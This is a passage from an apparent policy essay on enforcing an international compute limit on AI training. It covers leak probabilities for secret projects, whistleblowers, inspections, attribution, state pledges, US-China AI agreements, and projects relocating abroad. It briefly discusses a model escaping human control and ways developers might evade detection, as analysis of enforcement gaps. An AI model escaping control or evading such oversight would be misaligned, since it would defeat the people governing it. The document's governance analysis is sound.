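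Some of the other mechanisms on Scher's list would restrict research directly. Researchers whose work came close to a banned topic might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, and use work computers that inspectors monitor. A company with a compliance department could manage this, but a professor with four students might choose another topic even if the planned work was legal. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

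### Secret projects and the people who might report them

A secret project can't advertise, so it depends on people who know about it and keep quiet. Suppose that each of *n* participants has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that one person stays silent is 0.99, and the chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore

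chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Participants | Chance of a report within a year | Within 80 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 500 | over 99% | 67% |

The last column matters because Marin trained its latest model in about 80 days. With 100 participants, the first report would probably come after a run of that length had finished, but it might still come before the developers released or used the model.

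Large companies would have trouble keeping such a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, while Marin had ten full-time staff. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken this kind of detection over time.

A secret project that spreads its hardware across many people risks one of them talking. Concentrating a lot of hardware among a few people makes it more likely that the chip registry or invoices will reveal them. Small groups with few chips avoid both risks. They can't train a large model quickly, but they can modify one that somebody else has published.

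The example is optimistic in at least two ways, and the 1 percent is the easier to check. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Robert Grimes estimated leak rates from three real secrets that came out. The rate was about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM, an American surveillance program that involved up to 30,000 people over six years. The highest rate, from a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory, was 2.45 in 10,000. At that rate, a project with 500 participants would have only an 11 or 12 percent chance of exposure in a year.

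Those rates may not carry over to an AI agreement. Grimes used the largest plausible number of people for each secret, including many who may have known very little, which makes each person look less likely to leak than they were. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that never did makes leaks look more common than they are. No international office offered rewards and protection for reporting any of the three. Such an office might raise the rate a good deal, but even the FBI rate would have to rise fortyfold to reach 1 percent.

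The other optimistic assumption is independence. Grimes also makes it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the same formula, and it is doubtful for people who work together. They share a boss and perhaps a cause. Someone may have chosen them for their loyalty. Suppose there is an even chance that a group is completely loyal, so that nobody would ever report it, and an even chance that each member has a 2 percent yearly chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but now

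chance of a report = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

For 100 people, this gives a 43 percent chance that a state would hear about a secret project, instead of 63 percent. For 500, it gives 50 percent instead of over 99, and adding more people can't raise it further. If participants' loyalties are linked, a state that judges by the number of participants alone can be far too confident that it would hear about the project.

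The Soviet biological weapons program is an extreme case. Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1974 that presented itself as civilian, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. If 1 percent of 30,000 employees had reported it each year, there would have been about 300 reports annually. Western governments learned the full scale of the program only in 1989, when one of its senior biologists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. One such defection in 15 years is a rate of roughly two per million employees per year. Soviet scientists had no safe way to report anything and could rarely travel, so this rate is a poor guide to a volunteer network in an open society, though a better one to a project that a determined government protects.

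To count toward *n*, a person must also know enough to recognize a violation. A technician who maintains a few servers may not know that the project's total has passed a treaty limit, so *n* may be far smaller than the number of people the project employs.

A whistleblower program can raise the odds that an insider reports a project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI companies, Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors in a building the inspectors control. All meetings would be the same length, so an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. The meetings require a staff list, so they wouldn't work for a network whose members know each other only by screen names, though those members could still use an anonymous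 channel.

Scher considers whistleblower programs among the least invasive mechanisms because they don't require anyone to monitor the innocent. But false reports can still harm honest developers. If 1,000 honest projects have 20 members each, and each member has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of making a mistaken or malicious report, investigators will receive 20 false reports a year. Small labs could spend months answering them. Paying only for reports that investigators confirm, as Baker and colleagues suggest, removes much of the incentive to invent them. Rewards could also cause diplomatic problems, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that they could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

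### Checking a suspicion on the spot

Inspectors can use a report or a missing chip to decide where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so how well it works against an unwilling state is untested. The threat may have deterred violations, or governments may have found an open accusation too damaging to make.

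The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), these require unanimous approval from an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. That seems to let either country veto an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want one. Scher proposes search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. This might avoid the veto while still protecting the host from searches made without specific grounds for suspicion.

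At a small site, inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the registry and look for records of experiments, which researchers usually keep because they need them. At a hobbyist's home, however, inspectors might find only an ordinary computer with a model that anyone can download.

Inspection is the most intrusive of the methods. A university cluster may hold patients' records or unpublished work by dozens of groups not under suspicion, and a home computer holds a family's messages and photographs. An agreement could limit that harm by requiring specific evidence before a search and by letting inspectors take only what is relevant to the suspected violation. These limits would also slow inspections, which would help some violators.

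### Whose project is it?

Finding a banned training run doesn't necessarily show who was behind it. A government could run a program through a foundation or company that appears to be private, as the Soviet Union did with a weapons agency that looked civilian. An innocent government could also be blamed for a project that only rented chips on its territory or hired people from its universities. Four kinds of evidence would help tell these cases apart.

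| Evidence | Points toward the state | Points away from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the chips | The registry last recorded them at a state facility | Rental, purchase or donation records name private owners | Thieves can take a public laboratory's chips |
| Funding | Money comes from ministries or state contractors with no clear purpose | Known donors, customers or the participants paid | Honest labs also receive public grants |
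| Staff | Serving officials or military researchers run the project | Members have no employer in common | Many experts once worked for a government |
| Response to notice | Officials stall, change their story or refuse access | Officials stop the machines and share records | An innocent state may be protecting other secrets, and a guilty one may cooperate once caught |

The origin of the chips is the easiest of these for both sides to examine, because the registry would exist before the dispute began. But the registry identifies only the last recorded owner, who may not have used them. Funding and staff are harder to interpret for publicly funded labs. Apertus, for example, was a public project throughout, but it was not a hidden program, because the team published what it was doing.

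A state's response is often the most revealing evidence, but it can take a long time to interpret. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but a military laboratory had released the spores. Outside scientists could investigate there only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Prompt access would have exposed the false explanation, or cleared the government if it had been true.

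The reporting duties that Baker and colleagues suggest would provide evidence too, since a government that says nothing about a violation on its territory may be complicit. How much its silence proves depends on how likely an innocent government would have been to miss the project:

odds of complicity after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if complicit ÷ chance of silence if innocent)

Suppose investigators start with a 20 percent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 4, that a government is complicit in a project, and that a complicit government would stay silent about it 95 percent of the time. If the project is a large data center, an innocent government might overlook it, and so stay silent, 10 percent of the time. Silence would then multiply the odds of complicity by 9.5 and raise the suspicion to about 70 percent. If the project is in someone's garage, an innocent government might know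 nothing about it 90 percent of the time, and silence would raise the suspicion only to about 21 percent.

The test works much better after someone has told the government about the project, because the government can no longer plead ignorance. Baker and colleagues describe escalating steps for unclear cases, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, wider access and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the machines. Each step gives an innocent government a chance to clear itself, if the agreement specifies what it has to do and by when. An honest government might still fail to find a pseudonymous programmer, so investigators should give more weight to whether it searched than to whether it succeeded.

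The accuser's evidence may also be hard to check. The MIRI draft relies mainly on its members' own intelligence services to find secret projects, and Scher ranks them with whistleblowers as the most effective way to do so. But an intelligence service may refuse to say how it learned something, for fear of exposing an agent or an intercepted phone line. The accused government can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen, and other members can't easily tell whether the accusation is sound or merely convenient for the accuser. Chip records and inspection findings are better evidence in such a dispute because both governments can examine them.

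## What a state can credibly promise short of a guarantee

A partner can hold a state to a promise only if the partner can check whether the state has kept it. The state should also promise only what it can do itself, because it can't guarantee what a stranger will do on a home computer. The table applies both tests to six pledges a government could make about developers it doesn't closely oversee.

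| Pledge | Does the state control it? | Can a partner observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw work above the limit | Yes, if its legislature and courts agree | The law itself, but not how hard officials try to enforce it |
| Register AI chips | For new data-center chips, but much less for old chips and gaming cards | Yes, by checking samples against the registry |
| Attach conditions to university funding and public computers | Yes | Yes, from grant terms and computing centers' records |
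| Declare the projects it knows about | Yes | Only where the partner has its own information |
| Answer another state's notice by a deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Admit inspectors | At public sites; private ones may require consent or a warrant | Yes |

The easiest pledge for a state to announce is a ban on work above the limit, and its partners can read the statute the day it passes. They will find it harder to judge enforcement, because a year without prosecutions could reflect either full compliance or a failure to investigate. Undercover tests could help them tell the difference. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company and obtained a real license for radioactive material within 28 days. Two governments could agree to run similar tests on their AI agencies, perhaps by having someone try to assemble an undeclared cluster,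 and to share the results.

A state can credibly promise to keep a registry of new data-center chips and to search once for older ones. A promise to know where every chip is would be a guarantee, and the state would probably break it.

Conditions on public money pass both tests and don't need a criminal law. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but scientists with private money could continue. An AI condition would likewise fully cover Apertus but not Marin's latest run, which a private foundation paid for. The US Supreme Court also limited such conditions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), holding that the government can set terms for a program it funds but can't use the grant to control what the recipient says outside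 it. Under that ruling, a cap on grant-funded training would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a ban on publishing methods.

A pledge to declare known projects gives a state a reason not to look for them. If officials never read a network's website, they can truthfully say they didn't know about the network. The pledge works better alongside a promise to take specific steps, such as searching public model repositories every month and reporting the results. The partner can do the same search and compare lists.

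A pledge to answer notices is the most useful one for projects that neither government knew about at the start, because the partner knows when it sent the notice and whether a reply came. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. In ten days Marin's cluster did about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a third of a 10²⁴ limit, so a reply would have been due before the run passed the limit only if the notice had arrived by about day 22. A network running at Covenant-72B's speed would use 7 percent of the limit in the same time. The treaty would also have to specify what counts as an answer, or a state could meet every deadline without providing any useful information. At a minimum, an answer might name the responsible official, describe the steps taken so far and give the date of the next report.

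A partner can easily tell whether a state has let inspectors in, but the state may have less control over access than its diplomats suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to refuse a challenge inspection, but the 1998 American law that implements it lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security and requires a warrant if the site's owner objects. A government should pass a law granting the necessary search powers before it promises access to private AI clusters.

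Most of these pledges do little about someone fine-tuning a model at home.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have begun to build a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, though it was not designed for small developers. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither text defines an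 incident, sets a deadline for replying, or mentions private developers or open weights. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

The channel could still carry a warning about a small project. If American officials noticed a large training network with a coordinator in Shenzhen, they would now have somewhere to send the information. But a run that passes a compute limit without announcement may not look like an incident to anyone until the model does damage.

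According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added in a November 10 speech that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is more relevant to open weights, because a model that fails a test can be kept private only if it hasn't been released. However, the American testing framework exempts open-weight models, and exchanging practices wouldn't require either government to test any developer's models.

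The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A state can keep that promise by controlling its own armed forces, so keeping it depends little on small developers.

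The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, covers private developers, but only very large ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their frontier models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. A university group or a network of strangers has no board to report to. None of the four measures addresses what happens to a model once its weights are public, although Meta and Nvidia both publish weights.

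Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The signatories accepted that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The government therefore can't promise another state anything about developers who didn't sign. Amodei signed but called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

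### The precedent of Resolution 1540

Governments have already made promises worldwide about private actors they can't fully control. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear weapons technology abroad. His network had used ordinary companies in several countries, and some of those countries had no law against what the companies did. On April 28 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which bound every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, including those that hadn't joined the relevant weapons treaties.

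The resolution has three main demands. States must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against anyone who makes, acquires or uses such weapons, or who helps with or pays for an attempt to do so. To control the materials, states must also account for and guard them, police national borders and license exports. The resolution does not require states to guarantee that no terrorist will ever succeed.

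The Council asked states for first reports within six months, but two years after the resolution passed, 62 of the UN's 191 members hadn't sent one. By 2022 that number had fallen to about ten. A committee of the Council reads the reports, records each country's laws and matches countries that need help with others that offer it. It doesn't investigate suspected violations or punish states that don't comply.

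The work behind a report can take years, as it did in Malaysia. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship bound for Libya carrying centrifuge parts that a Malaysian engineering company had made for Khan's network. The company said it hadn't known what the parts were for, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law to apply. Malaysia passed one in 2010, six years after the resolution required it to.

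A violation by a non-state group doesn't automatically put the state in breach. UN and chemical weapons inspectors found that the Islamic State used mustard gas in Syria in 2015 and 2016, on territory the government had lost. The government had a dreadful record on chemical weapons, but nobody could reasonably have blamed it for failing to enforce a statute there.

The record suggests that a binding resolution can lead nearly every country to pass laws, though slowly. It also suggests that reports are much better evidence of what laws exist than of what officials do. It is hard to tell whether the resolution has prevented any attacks, since terrorists faced serious technical obstacles anyway.

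An AI version would face several disadvantages. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons already existed in 2004, so states broadly agreed on what to prohibit. No government wanted its citizens to own a nerve agent, whereas many want their citizens to publish AI models. Any of the Council's five permanent members could also veto a resolution, and Trump's comments in Shenzhen don't suggest much American interest in one.

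The definition of a non-state actor would also need to change. Resolution 1540 covers people and organizations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which might leave out a university lab training a model with government approval. For AI, a state would have to make promises about its own labs as well.

Weights also differ from uranium because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Biological materials are a closer comparison, because someone can grow a large supply from a small sample in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The committee's 2016 review found that states had done less about biological materials than about nuclear or chemical ones, which isn't encouraging for a pledge about weights.

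### How much risk is tolerable

Any pledge short of a guarantee leaves some chance that a small developer will break the limit. A government can live with that if the limit is far enough below the level at which models become dangerous, because it then has time to act after a run has crossed the line:

time needed to find and stop a run < (dangerous level − limit) ÷ compute per day

Suppose that the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table shows how long Marin's cluster, or a network as fast as Covenant-72B's, would take to get from the limit to the dangerous level. It assumes that better methods cut the dangerous level to a third of its previous value each year while the limit stays fixed.

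| Years after signing | Dangerous level (FLOP) | Marin's cluster | Network at Covenant-72B's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 8.7 years | 39 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 4 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 5 weeks |

A state that needs three months to find and stop a project could tolerate either of these for almost three years. By the fourth year, it would have to lower the limit or find and stop projects much faster. The network column is probably too generous, since networks have been growing.

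The calculation also assumes that stopping a run ends it, which may not be true if the developers have published intermediate copies. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model may have no such margin.

The main argument for tolerating the last few violations is that eliminating them would mean monitoring home computers and questioning graduate students, even though a handful of companies train models with hundreds of times as much compute as any small developer. Amodei writes that people "can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. That claim is mainly about how carefully developers train and test their models, and whether they withhold one when something looks wrong. It is less reassuring about a network in which nobody has the authority to withhold a model.

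MIRI's researchers reject this comparison of costs for superintelligence, because they think one careless project anywhere could end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. If no one can undo the harm, small yearly risks add up over a long halt:

chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

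A leftover risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 3 percent over thirty years, and one in a hundred comes to 26 percent. To stay under 10 percent over thirty years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.35 percent. A yearly risk that is acceptable during a pause of a few months could therefore be far too high for the longer halt MIRI wants.

But the MIRI draft also accepts some remaining risk, since it leaves the smallest clusters and training runs unmonitored, evidently on the assumption that no one could build superintelligence with so little computing power, at least for now.

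A government could also spend the money on defenses. It can fix vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch for new diseases without having to find hobbyist developers. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Spending on these defenses also makes a good pledge, since a government controls its own budget and a partner can see much of what it buys. The partner may not gain much from it, though. Early detection of a new virus helps every country, but a more secure American power grid doesn't protect China.

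Building defenses seems the better way to counter hacking with today's open-weight models, because software companies can often fix a flaw in days. The case for defenses is much weaker against a model that escapes human control, because nobody knows what would stop it. The MIRI draft rejects early support for defenders as an alternative because no one yet knows how to make such a system safe. A halt could also make defense harder while it lasts, because open models would catch up and defenders would lose their head start.

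### Projects that move abroad

A developer that can't work in one country can try another. Among small developers, hobbyists have little reason to move, and a national university can't move. Marin's ten full-time staff could, but they would need someone in the new country to rent them chips. The coordinator of a training network could move with a laptop and leave the participants' machines where they are.

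The MIRI Technical Governance Team has explained why countries outside an agreement are dangerous. They could build superintelligence, host research that a member state wanted to hide, or attract some of the relatively few people who can improve frontier AI. Their companies would avoid the cost of complying, so competitors in member states would lobby their governments to leave. Members also need to monitor every such country, which is expensive at the start, when few members share the cost.

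The team argues that a coalition could still succeed if it controlled the chip supply. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make competitive hardware, and their existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Inspectors at the coalition's data centers would keep outsiders from renting chips there for banned work.

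A member state's research ban would also bind its citizens and companies when they are abroad. The coalition would pay former AI developers to work on safer problems. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and to the coalition's markets for AI services. If they approached superintelligence anyway, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

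This is a reasonable plan for stopping a government from building a huge data center. It works less well against a small project that has moved, because it needs so few chips. If 10,000 of the roughly one million chips that investigators might fail to trace ended up in one country outside the agreement, and each matched an H100, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in under ten months.

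Waiting for old chips to fail may not help much either. Suppose half of them broke within five years, while researchers outside the coalition made training 1.5 times as efficient each year, half the usual estimate. The surviving chips could then train a better model than the full set could at the start:

½ × 1.5⁵ ≈ 3.8 times the effective compute

The MIRI team concedes that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Scher, that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed very few chips. But the other half may well have needed far more, and a country also needs capable researchers, so the team could still be right about the timing.

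The plan also depends on China. The team says China is trying to replicate each step of the chip supply chain but is making slow progress. If China stayed outside the coalition, members could delay Chinese AI companies but would have much less hope of stopping them, and small developers everywhere could keep downloading those companies' models.

The threat of force would be most credible against weak countries. Attacking a data center in a nuclear-armed state could start a war worse than most of the harms a small developer might cause, so a coalition would presumably do it only if it believed the alternative was extinction. It would also have to be sure its intelligence was correct, because a cluster that appears to be training a banned model might be running a hospital's chatbot.

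The MIRI team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice, and suffered severe sanctions. The MIRI draft would make a departing state spend twelve months helping to neutralize its clusters, and would leave it open to the same escalating measures afterward. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons and has kept them for twenty years. Other countries have lived with that, but by MIRI's own account they could not survive one unsafe superintelligence.
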